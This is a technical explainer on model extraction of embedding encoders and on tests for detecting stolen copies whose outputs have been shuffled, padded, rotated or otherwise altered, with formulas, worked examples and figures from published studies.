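# Detecting stolen encoders when the thief alters their outputs

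## Encoders, model extraction and the question a detection test must answer

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input (an image, a passage of text, a graph of linked records) into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs work with the embedding instead of the raw input. A search engine can embed a query and return the documents with the nearest embeddings, and an image classifier can be a single layer of weights that maps embeddings to labels. Companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai have sold embeddings through paid interfaces, known as embedding services. Anyone who buys enough embeddings can train an encoder that imitates the seller's, which is called model extraction. The thief can then shuffle, pad or rotate the numbers that the copy returns so that they no longer resemble the original's. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for tests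 that can still identify the copy without flagging honestly trained encoders.

### Training without labels

Most of these encoders come from self-supervised training, which takes its training signal from the data and so needs no human labels. For images, the common approach is contrastive learning. SimCLR, a contrastive method described in *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), starts from a batch of $N$ images and makes two random variants of each, for instance by flipping it, changing its colours or turning it grey. Two variants of the same image form a positive pair, and variants of different images form negative pairs. Training adjusts the encoder to give positive pairs similar embeddings and negative pairs dissimilar ones.

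"Similar" here means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ among the $2N$ variants, the loss (the number that training drives down) is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

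where $z$ is the embedding after it has passed through a small extra network, usually discarded after training, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest negative pairs count. This is the InfoNCE loss. It is still in everyday use: *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a family of text encoders, relies on it.

The loss depends on the $z$ vectors only through their cosines, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. As a result, the first or fortieth coordinate need not represent the same thing in two encoders trained from different random starts. A copy's coordinates do tend to match its victim's, and much of the detection literature relies on this difference.

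Encoders are expensive to train. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI trained CLIP, its encoder for images and captions, on 400 million image–text pairs, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours. An owner who keeps such a model private and sells only its embeddings still reveals a lot with each answer. A standard image encoder returns 2,048 numbers per image, while a classifier returns a label or a short list of scores, as Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. When they copied one encoder both ways, the copy trained on embeddings reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the copy trained on labels reached 66.9%. The gap widens when the thief's images look nothing like the owner's. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, queried a CIFAR10 encoder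 with photographs of house numbers. Classifiers built on the copy and on the victim gave the same answer for 51% of inputs when the thief had embeddings, and for 19% when the thief had only labels.

### Extraction step by step

The thesis *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) divides the attack into three steps: query the service, collect the embeddings, and train on the resulting pairs.

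The thief pays for each query, so the number of queries matters more than their kind. They need no labels and need not come from the owner's training data. Liu and colleagues' attack worked about equally well with a subset of the owner's data, new data of the same kind and data of a different kind. They also reused each purchased embedding. An encoder trained by contrastive learning gives nearly the same embedding to an image and to its flipped or recoloured variants, so the thief can buy the original's embedding once and use it as the target for all the variants.

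Once the thief has saved the embeddings, they can train a copy without further access to the service. *TALAS* (2026), a method for compressing text encoders, trains its smaller models from stored embeddings alone. Closing the thief's account after the embeddings have been collected therefore does not prevent the copying.

For the training step, write $f_v$ for the victim encoder, $f_s$ for the copy and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for a batch of queries. The plainest loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between the two embeddings of each query, each with $n$ numbers:

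$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\,\|f_v(x_i)-f_s(x_i)\|^2$$

The alternative is to reuse InfoNCE, with the victim's and the copy's embeddings of the same query as the positive pair. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, write it out as

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(x_i),f_v(x_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{h\neq f_s(x_i)}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(x_i),h)/\tau)}$$

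where $h$ runs over all the other embeddings in the batch, the victim's and the copy's alike. The full loss averages this term, and its mirror image with the two encoders exchanged, over the batch.

MSE treats each query separately. Cont-Steal, the contrastive attack of Sha and colleagues, also pushes the copy's embedding of one image away from its embeddings of all the others, which helps fix its position. In one of their tests, the copy's accuracy rose from 0.457 with MSE to 0.714 with Cont-Steal. Contrastive training doesn't always do better, though. When Dziedzic and colleagues sent 50,000 CIFAR10 images to an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, MSE gave a better copy for CIFAR10 classification than the contrastive loss InfoNCE (75.7% against 61.8%). With 200,000 ImageNet queries, InfoNCE gave the better copy (79.0% against 56.1%).

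For detection the choice between the two matters less than what they have in common. For vectors of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|=\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(a,b))}$$

so a smaller distance and a higher cosine similarity are the same thing, and both losses pull the copy's embeddings onto the victim's, coordinate by coordinate. A thief who leaves the copy's outputs alone is easy to catch.

One training method avoids this from the start. *Giga-Embeddings* trains its smallest model to reproduce the similarities a larger model computes between a query and several candidate texts. The loss depends only on those similarities, so the two models can return vectors of different lengths. Matching the vectors directly would then require an extra learned layer to convert between lengths. A thief who trained a copy this way would reproduce the victim's similarities between texts, but not the coordinates of its vectors.

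### What a copy is worth

The usual measure is downstream accuracy, which is the share of correct answers from a single linear layer trained for some task on the frozen encoder's embeddings. In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues measured it for a victim trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and for copies made with InfoNCE and ImageNet queries. The table's columns are five standard image-classification tasks, and the entries are percentages.

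| Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

A thief with about a fifth as many images as the owner got a copy that was nearly as good as the original on the easy task (Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing) and about 14 points worse on the hundred-class one. These figures are dated and matter here mainly because several detection methods were first tested on copies of this quality, and a poor copy carries weaker traces of its victim than a good one.

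By 2022, copying a commercial encoder could cost far less than paying to use it. Liu and colleagues paid $16 to copy Clarifai's encoder, compared with $931.60 to train and test four classifiers through the paid service. Their copy of CLIP took 53.9 hours on one graphics processor and kept at least 93% of the original's accuracy on four tasks. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading text encoders of OpenAI and Cohere, using embeddings that cost an estimated $88 and $68 respectively. On BEIR, a broad set of search benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, their larger copies averaged 46.7 against 52.5 for OpenAI's encoder, and 47.1 against 52.8 for Cohere's.

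Work from 2025 and 2026 has further reduced the compute and queries needed to make a good copy of an encoder. Some of the best evidence comes from research on compression rather than theft. *LEAF* (Vujanic and Rückstieß, 2025) compresses text encoders by training a small model only to minimize its distance from a larger model's embeddings, as an extraction attack would. The 23-million-parameter copy kept 96.1% of the larger model's search performance after at most 100 hours of training on a single GPU. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used plain mean squared error to copy an encoder pretrained on many graphs. The copy took 0.07% of the victim's training time and lost 0.0015 in average accuracy over seven datasets. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the attacker needs few queries because it first builds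 an encoder locally, without contacting the victim, and uses it to choose which queries to send.

A service can try to make its encoder harder to copy by rounding its outputs, setting small values to zero or adding noise, though this makes the outputs somewhat less useful to honest customers. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of models to recognise which of these defences is in place and another to undo it, and reports that this raises the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%. Such defences therefore seem unlikely to prevent copying for long, so the owner needs a way to recognise a copy afterwards.

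### What the tester must decide

The owner's original is the victim encoder. The encoder under test is the suspect, and *CITED* (2026), a paper on graph models, states the two possibilities: the suspect is a copy of the victim, or somebody trained it independently. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, give "copy" an exact meaning. Let $h(x)$ be the victim's embedding of input $x$. A suspect with embeddings $h'(x)$ is a copy if there are functions $\hat h$ and $\phi$ such that, for every realistic input,

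$$\|\hat h(x)-h(x)\|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad h'(x)=\phi(\hat h(x))$$

Here $\hat h$ is the imitation, accurate to within a small error $\epsilon$, and $\phi$, the output alteration, is whatever the thief does to the embeddings before anyone sees them. The definition covers a thief who trains directly on altered targets and never computes $\hat h$.

Without a restriction on $\phi$, every honest competitor would count as a copy if the victim gives every input a different embedding, because any encoder is then some function of the victim's embeddings, though perhaps an extremely jagged one. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti therefore assume that $\phi$ stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed bounds. A detection method is robust only relative to a set of permitted alterations like this one, and to an invariant, a quantity that those alterations leave unchanged.

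Papers differ on what counts as an "independent" encoder. In the dataset-inference paper, Dziedzic and colleagues call an encoder independent if its maker neither queried the victim nor had the owner's private training data. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti suggest setting the alarm threshold with independent encoders trained on the same data as the victim. An encoder that a rival trained from scratch on the owner's private data is therefore independent in the second sense but not the first. The wider sense, which covers any encoder trained without the victim's outputs, suits a charge of copying better, since two firms can legitimately train on the same public pictures. A positive result does not prove wrongdoing either, because a model compressed with the owner's permission would also, correctly, test as a copy.

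Testers' access to the suspect encoder also varies. In *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the owner can only send inputs to the suspect and read its outputs, while the thief controls the suspect completely and may change each embedding before returning it. Dziedzic and colleagues instead assume an arbitrator, such as law enforcement, who has the owner's private training data and can look inside all the encoders involved. An owner can run the first kind of test alone from an ordinary customer account, but the second requires someone to persuade or compel the suspect's maker to cooperate.

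The evidence comes in three kinds. A fingerprint is evidence from a model's natural behaviour, with nothing added to the model. Dataset inference tests whether the suspect encoder responds differently to the owner's private training data than to fresh data of the same kind. A watermark is a signal that the owner adds to the encoder or its outputs, hoping that copies will inherit it, so it must be in place before the theft.

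Many of these methods end in a hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming, roughly, that the suspect encoder is independent, and rejects that assumption only if the measurements would be very unlikely under it. The p-value is the probability, if the assumption held, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Dziedzic and colleagues declare theft when the p-value is below 0.05 and otherwise call the result inconclusive, so their test cannot show that an encoder was not stolen.

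A false positive is an independent encoder wrongly declared a copy. A p-value threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to one in twenty only if the assumptions behind the calculation are right. The p-value typically comes from running thousands of inputs through one suspect encoder, and with that many inputs a small accidental difference can appear highly significant. The dependable way to check the false positive rate is to run the test on many independent encoders and count how many it declares copies.

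Some papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent encoder. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods but less useful to an owner deciding whether to accuse someone. Its reliability also depends on how many independent encoders the researchers tried. A test that wrongly flags one in ten independent encoders still has a 12% chance of flagging none in a trial of twenty.

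## Ways to alter a copy's outputs and what each leaves unchanged

A copy's coordinates normally correspond to its victim's, and the thief applies the output alteration $\phi$ to hide this. If the copy's embedding of an input is $e$, a column of $n$ numbers, the customer receives $e'=\phi(e)$. The thief normally picks $\phi$ once and applies it to every embedding, so relations among embeddings can survive even when no single embedding resembles its original.

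### The alterations

Shuffling puts the coordinates in a new, fixed order. In matrix form $e'=Pe$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Shifting is a special case. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionMarker*, a paper on watermarks for text embeddings, move every coordinate along by 100 places and wrap the last 100 round to the front:

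$$e'=(e_{n-99},\dots,e_n,\,e_1,\dots,e_{n-100})$$

Zero padding appends zeros to the vector, $e'=(e_1,\dots,e_n,0,\dots,0)$, and shuffling the coordinates afterwards scatters them. Uniform scaling multiplies every embedding by the same number, $e'=\alpha e$ with $\alpha>0$. Translation adds the same vector to every embedding, $e'=e+d$.

Rotation replaces each output $e$ with $e'=Re$, where $R^{\top}R=I$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues also require $\det R=1$, which rules out mirror images. Nothing below depends on that requirement, so "rotation" here covers every matrix with $R^{\top}R=I$, including those that shuffle coordinates.

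A general invertible linear map is $e'=Ae$, where $A$ is any square matrix with an inverse. It can stretch some directions and squeeze others. Adding a constant vector $b$ gives an affine map, $e'=Ae+b$. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists rescalings, translations, rotations and invertible linear maps among the affine maps.

Projecting to more dimensions and dropping dimensions both change the number of coordinates by more than padding does. Projection computes $e'=Be$, where $B$ has $m>n$ rows and rank $n$, so different embeddings stay different. If the entries of $B$ are drawn at random from a normal distribution and $m=5n$, the map stretches directions fairly evenly. For large $n$, it stretches the most-stretched direction about 2.6 times as much as the least-stretched one. A square random matrix is usually far more uneven. Dropping dimensions keeps only $k<n$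 of the coordinates. Yang and colleagues keep the first 1,024.

Coordinate-wise functions change each coordinate separately, $e'_j=g(e_j)$. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti try tanh, exp, the sigmoid, cubes and fifth powers, among others. How much these functions distort an embedding depends on the size of its coordinates, so a claim of robustness to tanh is hard to interpret without knowing the embeddings' scale. A text embedding of length 1 with 1,536 coordinates has typical entries of about 0.026 in size. At that size, tanh changes almost nothing ($\tanh 0.026\approx0.02599$), and exp is nearly the same as adding 1 to every coordinate ($e^{0.026}\approx1.0263$). For entries of 3 and 4, tanh returns 0.995 and 0.999, which nearly erases the difference between them.

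### Altering the answers or training on altered targets

The thief can leave the copy unchanged and apply $\phi$ to its outputs, which takes little compute. Shuffling needs no arithmetic, and a full rotation of 1,536 coordinates takes about 2.4 million multiplications, which is small compared with running an encoder with a hundred million weights. The thief can also switch to a new map at any time, for instance after a complaint.

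An affine map need not even remain a separate step. If the copy's last layer computes $e=Uz+u$ from the layer below it, then

$$Ae+b=(AU)z+(Au+b)$$

which is one layer of the same kind with different weights. An inspector who opened the copy would find nothing attached to the end of it.

Alternatively, the thief can alter the purchased embeddings first and train the copy to output $\phi(f_v(x))$ directly, as the thief does in Yang and colleagues' account. A rotation $R$ makes training no harder, because $\|Re_v-Re_s\|=\|e_v-e_s\|$ and the mean squared error is therefore unchanged. An uneven stretch changes what the copy learns. If the thief multiplies one coordinate by 10, squared errors in that coordinate count 100 times as much, so the copy will fit it at the expense of the others.

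*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* raises the concern that if an owner used a complicated nonlinear map as a watermark, the embeddings could lose much of their usefulness and an imitator might fail to learn the pattern. A thief may likewise have trouble training such a map into the copy as a disguise. Whether the thief trains the map in or applies it afterward, the resulting embeddings have the form $\phi(\hat h(x))$.

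### A worked example with three embeddings

Take three embeddings, each of length 5:

$$a=(3,4,0),\qquad b=(0,4,3),\qquad c=(4,0,3)$$

The thief moves the last coordinate of each vector to the front, which gives $(0,3,4)$, $(3,0,4)$ and $(3,4,0)$. Each original vector has an inner product of 12 with its shuffled version, so their cosine is $12/25=0.48$. An unaltered copy would give a cosine of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates of both signs, so a random shuffle would bring the cosine close to 0.

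The shuffle does not change the inner products between the vectors, which are still 16 for $a$ and $b$, 12 for $a$ and $c$, and 9 for $b$ and $c$. This is because shuffling only reorders the terms of each sum.

Next the thief appends a zero to each vector, which leaves every inner product between them unchanged. The altered vectors now have four coordinates, so their cosine with the three-coordinate originals is undefined. Finally the thief adds the constant $(0,0,-4,1)$ to each vector, and the embeddings become $(0,3,0,1)$, $(3,0,0,1)$ and $(3,4,-4,1)$.

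| Quantity | Original | Shuffled and padded | Constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product of $a$ and $b$ | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Inner product of $a$ and $c$ | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Inner product of $b$ and $c$ | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Cosine of $a$ and $b$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Cosine of $a$ and $c$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Cosine of $b$ and $c$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Distance from $a$ to $b$ | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
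| Distance from $a$ to $c$ | 5.10 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Distance from $b$ to $c$ | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

Adding a constant vector to every embedding changes the inner products and cosines. For example, $a$ and $b$ go from the most similar pair by cosine to the least similar. Distances stay the same because the constant cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another. A tester who doesn't know the constant can still remove it by subtracting each set's average embedding from every embedding in that set, after which the inner products agree again.

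Doubling all the numbers would double the distances and preserve their ratios, so $a$ would still be 0.83 times as far from $b$ as from $c$. If the thief instead multiplies only the first coordinate of the shuffled vectors by 10, the three distances become 30.1, 30.3 and 5.66. $b$ and $c$, which were the farthest apart, are now by far the closest. Somebody who knew the change could still undo it by dividing that coordinate by 10. More generally, a linear formula still predicts the altered embeddings from the originals.

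The order of the steps can matter too. Many services return vectors of length 1, and a thief who has added a constant may rescale each vector to length 1 so that the outputs look normal. This rescaling does not preserve distances, because each vector gets its own scaling factor. In the example, $a$ and $b$ would go from being the closest pair to being the farthest apart.

### Why customers barely notice

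Most customers train something on top of the embeddings. A linear classifier computes scores $s=We+\beta$ from weights $W$ and a bias $\beta$. If the customer receives $e'=Ae+b$ instead, the weights $W'=WA^{-1}$ and the bias $\beta'=\beta-WA^{-1}b$ give the same scores:

$$W'e'+\beta'=WA^{-1}(Ae+b)+\beta-WA^{-1}b=We+\beta$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation for a linear map between layers of a network, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) extends it to maps that also add a constant. In the example, a classifier that scores each original vector by its first coordinate minus its second gives $-1$, $-4$ and $4$. A classifier that subtracts the third coordinate and 4 from the second gives the same scores on the shuffled, padded and translated vectors.

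The customer never does this conversion because they train on the altered embeddings from the start, which produces suitable weights. Someone who reused a classifier trained on the victim's embeddings would notice the alteration immediately.

Such weights exist, but training may not find them equally easily. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and that the result can depend on scale when training stops early. Rotations don't affect this, but an uneven stretch does. So a thief should expect shuffling and rotation to make training no harder, and a severe stretch to make it somewhat harder.

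Lee and Kondor also prove a converse. Suppose two sets of embeddings with the same number of coordinates yield identical scores through linear layers. If the embeddings span every direction and the layers have full rank, a single invertible linear map connects the two sets, or an affine one when the layers have biases. So an alteration that is neither linear nor affine can't preserve the scores of every linear classifier. It may still leave any one customer unaffected. For example, a ten-class classifier on 2,048 coordinates depends on at most ten directions, so damage in the others doesn't change its scores.

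A search engine may rank documents by cosine similarity without training anything on the encoder's outputs. Shuffling, padding, rotation and uniform scaling leave those rankings unchanged, but adding a constant, as with $a$ and $b$, or stretching unevenly can reverse them. A thief who sells to search companies therefore has fewer safe alterations than one who sells to people training classifiers. The measurements below all come from trained classifiers, so they probably understate how much alterations harm search.

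### The measured cost

Zhang and colleagues applied a random mixture of rotation (by any angle), scaling (by a factor of 0.1 to 10) and translation (by −10 to 10 in each component). They trained the same small network on the original and the altered embeddings and averaged the results of ten repetitions. The LFW task is judging whether two photographs show the same person, using one of two image encoders. The other tasks classify emails (Enron Spam), sentences from film reviews (SST2) and news articles (AG News and MIND). The last column gives the accuracy of a copy the researchers trained from the victim's embeddings. All entries are percentages.

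| Task | Victim | Victim, altered | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, MobileNet encoder | 98.23 | 98.12 | 96.35 |
| LFW, Inception-ResNet encoder | 98.78 | 98.70 | 98.33 |
| Enron Spam | 96.32 | 94.80 | 94.10 |
| SST2 | 95.78 | 94.86 | 91.12 |
| AG News | 95.20 | 94.26 | 93.30 |
| MIND | 79.16 | 76.32 | 75.31 |

In all six cases, altering the embeddings reduced accuracy less than copying the encoder did. The largest loss from altering them, 2.84 points on MIND, is not trivial, but the thief could probably avoid much of it. A translation vector with 1,536 components drawn from that range is typically about 226 units long, while the embeddings have length 1 before scaling. A network trained on the altered embeddings therefore has to detect small differences between vectors that all include the same, much larger constant. A smaller constant should reduce accuracy less, and rotation shouldn't reduce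 it at all.

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) provides more evidence, from a defence that uses the same kinds of alteration. The service alters its own embeddings differently for each account, so that a thief with several accounts cannot simply pool the answers. Honest customers also receive altered embeddings, so the researchers measured how much accuracy they lose. For an ImageNet-trained encoder and a linear classifier on CIFAR10, accuracy was 90.41% with no alteration, 90.40% with padding and shuffling, 90.24% with an affine map and 90.18% with all three.

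The researchers' most drastic option converts each embedding to a string of zeros and ones according to a random partition of the space. This lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, to 88.78%. To test whether the changes could be undone, the researchers sent the same inputs through two accounts and trained a linear model to convert one account's embeddings into the other's. The binary version gave the worst match, even with 10,000 shared inputs. A thief who accepts the loss in accuracy can therefore alter the embeddings in a way that a linear model does not recover well.

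Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that a thief will avoid dropping dimensions because it loses information, but Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the loss is small for large text encoders. They removed a third of the 1,536 numbers in each embedding from an OpenAI encoder. Accuracy went from 93.23% to 93.29% on SST2, from 77.19% to 76.88% on MIND and from 93.64% to 93.40% on AG News.

Shifting the coordinates raised SST2 accuracy by about half a point, to 93.73%. A shift can't add information, so a difference of that size is evidently within the noise of these experiments. Accuracy on the same task was 93.46% after a random shuffle, 93.64% after tanh and 93.21% after a random projection. The tanh result is expected for unit-length embeddings, which tanh hardly changes.

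The disagreement about dropping dimensions may be due to differences in output size. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's graph encoders return between 8 and 64 numbers, and losing a third of 8 coordinates is plausibly much worse than losing a third of 1,536. A detection method can more safely assume that the thief never drops dimensions when the encoder's output is small.

### Alterations that damage the product

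The thief could defeat far more tests by changing the map with every query, but this would make the outputs less useful to customers. If the service shuffled the entries of each vector into a fresh random order, a customer could no longer tell $(3,4,0)$, $(0,4,3)$ and $(4,0,3)$ apart, because all three contain the numbers 0, 3 and 4. Submitting the same document twice could also return two different vectors. A classifier could not adjust its weights to a map that changes with every input.

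Random noise has the same problem in a milder form, and the damage depends on the amount. Dubiński and colleagues report that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers accuracy by less than one point. Their figures for larger amounts are hard to reconcile. In one place they say accuracy on four tasks falls to 10%, the level of random guessing, at a standard deviation of about 0.5. In another, they say noise of 10 lowers it by between 15% and just over 40%. Noise strong enough to hide a copy could also harm the product. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti add that the thief doesn't know how much noise is enough, because the detection threshold depends on the scores of independent encoders that only the tester has.

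Merging embeddings is the other way to lose information. If $\phi(e_1)=\phi(e_2)$ for two different embeddings, no later computation can separate them. In the extreme case, the copy returns the zero vector for every input, which makes it undetectable but also useless. Milder merging can leave the outputs useful if customers don't need the distinctions it erases, as with truncation and binary strings.

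A thief could transform each customer's embeddings with a different fixed map, as Dubiński and colleagues' defence does. This would have little effect on customers, since they normally use only their own embeddings. A tester who sends all the queries from one account would still face a single map, but one who combines answers from several accounts would be mixing outputs from different maps and could miss a copy.

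A thief might also divide the embedding space into regions and rotate each one differently. This is still a fixed function, so customers get the same answer to the same query, but neighbouring embeddings on either side of a boundary can end up far apart. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's limit on how much $\phi$ may stretch distances excludes such jumps. How much these jumps would reduce accuracy is still an open question in this literature.

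### Which quantities survive

One invariant did not appear in the worked example, because it concerns how embeddings respond to their inputs. Suppose that nudging an input $x$ in some direction $w$ leaves the copy's embedding unchanged, to first order. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti call this a stationary point. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_w h'(x)=J_\phi\,\nabla_w\hat h(x)$$

where $\nabla_w$ is the rate of change in direction $w$ and $J_\phi$ is the matrix of $\phi$'s partial derivatives. If the rate of change is zero before the alteration, it is zero afterwards, whatever smooth map the thief chose. The reverse holds only if $J_\phi$ never turns a nonzero change into zero. Dropping dimensions violates that condition, since some input changes move only the dropped coordinates. Cubing violates it wherever a coordinate equals 0, because the slope $3e_j^2$ vanishes there.

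These invariants relate the copy's embeddings before and after the alteration, so copying errors still weaken the link to the victim. Small errors change distances only slightly, because if every embedding is within $\epsilon$ of the victim's, no distance is off by more than $2\epsilon$. They can affect rates of change much more, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have quite different slopes.

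Linear predictability is evidence of copying only if the tester uses enough inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when embeddings have at least as many coordinates as there are test inputs, any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all full-rank embeddings. This applies to the worked example, where the three vectors are linearly independent, so a linear map can turn them into any other three vectors, including an honest competitor's. For an encoder with 1,536 coordinates, the tester needs well over 1,536 inputs.

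To help detect copying, a quantity that survives alteration must also differ between copies and independently trained encoders. Some of the most durable quantities differ less than one would like. Ratios of distances between examples, for instance, survive Zhang and colleagues' whole mixture of alterations, but Kornblith and colleagues observe that networks trained from different random starts develop similar distances. Partial agreement in these ratios is therefore weak evidence of copying.

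In the table, "yes" means the alteration leaves the quantity exactly the same. For linear predictability, it means a linear formula with a constant term computes the altered embedding from the original. The last column shows whether the altered copy keeps the same stationary points.

| Alteration | Coordinates | Inner products | Distances | Distance ratios | Linear predictability | Stationary points |
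|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling or shifting | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero padding at the end | yes, plus zeros | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a constant | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform scaling | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rotation, scaling and a constant together | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
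| General invertible linear map | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Projection to more dimensions, general | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dropping dimensions | only those kept | no | no | no | yes, but not in reverse | old ones stay, new ones can appear |
| Tanh or exp on each coordinate | no | no | no | no | only roughly, for small values | yes |
| A fresh shuffle for every query | no | no | no | no | no | no |

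## Comparing outputs directly, and why shuffling defeats it

The simplest test for copying is to send the same inputs to both encoders and check whether the outputs match. Dziedzic and colleagues turned this into a score in their dataset-inference paper. They used it mainly to measure how faithful a copy is and set no threshold for an accusation. But they also suggested using it to support their main test, which relies on the owner's training data.

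### The cosine score

The researchers take 20,000 random images from the owner's training set and embed each one with both encoders. They centre each encoder's embeddings by subtracting that encoder's average embedding, then divide every vector by its length. If $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the resulting unit vectors for image $i$, the score is the average absolute cosine:

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|v_i^{\top}s_i|$$

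Centring matters because many image encoders return mostly non-negative numbers, and two lists of non-negative numbers have a positive cosine even if they are unrelated. This is why $(3,4,0)$ and its shuffled version had a cosine of 0.48 in the earlier example.

An unaltered copy scores high because both extraction losses train its embeddings to be close to the victim's, and for unit vectors a smaller distance means a higher cosine. The losses act on the embeddings before centring, but a good copy also has nearly the same average embedding as the victim, so centring subtracts nearly the same vector from both. Independent encoders are not trained to match the victim, and their cosines with it average about 0, which corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The best copy of the CIFAR10 victim had a cosine score of 0.95 and an average distance of about 0.32.

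The table gives scores for one copy of each of three victims. The thief queried the CIFAR10 and ImageNet victims with SVHN house numbers, and the SVHN victim with CIFAR10 images.

| Encoder tested | CIFAR10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, unaltered | 0.504 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Copy, shuffled | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Copy, padded with zeros | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
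| Copy, "transformed" | 0.504 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Two independent encoders | 0.0001, 0.0007 | 0.007, 0.009 | 0.0018, 0.002 |

The separation is very wide for unaltered copies, and it holds even for poor ones. A copy made with only 500 queries to the CIFAR10 victim scored 0.07, although a classifier built on it reached 22.3% accuracy on CIFAR10.

The published scores for independent encoders are lower than the formula would give. In 512 dimensions, the absolute cosine of two random directions averages about 0.035, far above 0.0001. The published figures match the signed averages in the paper's appendix with the minus signs removed, so the researchers evidently averaged before taking the absolute value. A tester who follows the formula as written should expect independent encoders to score a few hundredths, which is far below 0.504 but close to the score of the 500-query copy.

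### What the alterations do to it

After a shuffle, the score multiplies mismatched coordinates, such as the victim's first and the copy's fortieth. Some products are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. The shuffled copy of the SVHN victim scored lower than both independent encoders, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag them. A random rotation would have much the same effect, since a shuffle is one kind of rotation.

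Padding is a weaker disguise than its score of 0.007 suggests. The researchers' version can insert zeros at random positions, which shifts the later coordinates to new positions. But an inserted coordinate is zero for every input, so a tester can delete every coordinate that never varies, leaving the rest in their original order. This fails if the thief also shuffles the coordinates.

The paper's examples of a transform are scaling and adding a constant, and preparing the embeddings removes both. Centring removes the constant, as in the earlier worked example, and dividing by the length removes the scale. The score must therefore stay at 0.504 whatever scale and constant the thief picks. An uneven stretch or a rotation would not cancel in this way, so the "transform" row does not show robustness to linear maps in general.

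The paper's main text describes centring as subtracting each coordinate's average over all images, but its appendix describes it as subtracting from each embedding the average of its own coordinates. The appendix version removes an added constant only if it is the same in every coordinate, so a tester should use the main-text version.

### The mutual information score

The same paper contains a second score, meant to survive such alterations. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For $X$ and $Y$ with joint density $\mu(x,y)$ and separate densities $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, define it as

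$$I(X,Y)=\iint \mu(x,y)\,\log\frac{\mu(x,y)}{\mu_x(x)\,\mu_y(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

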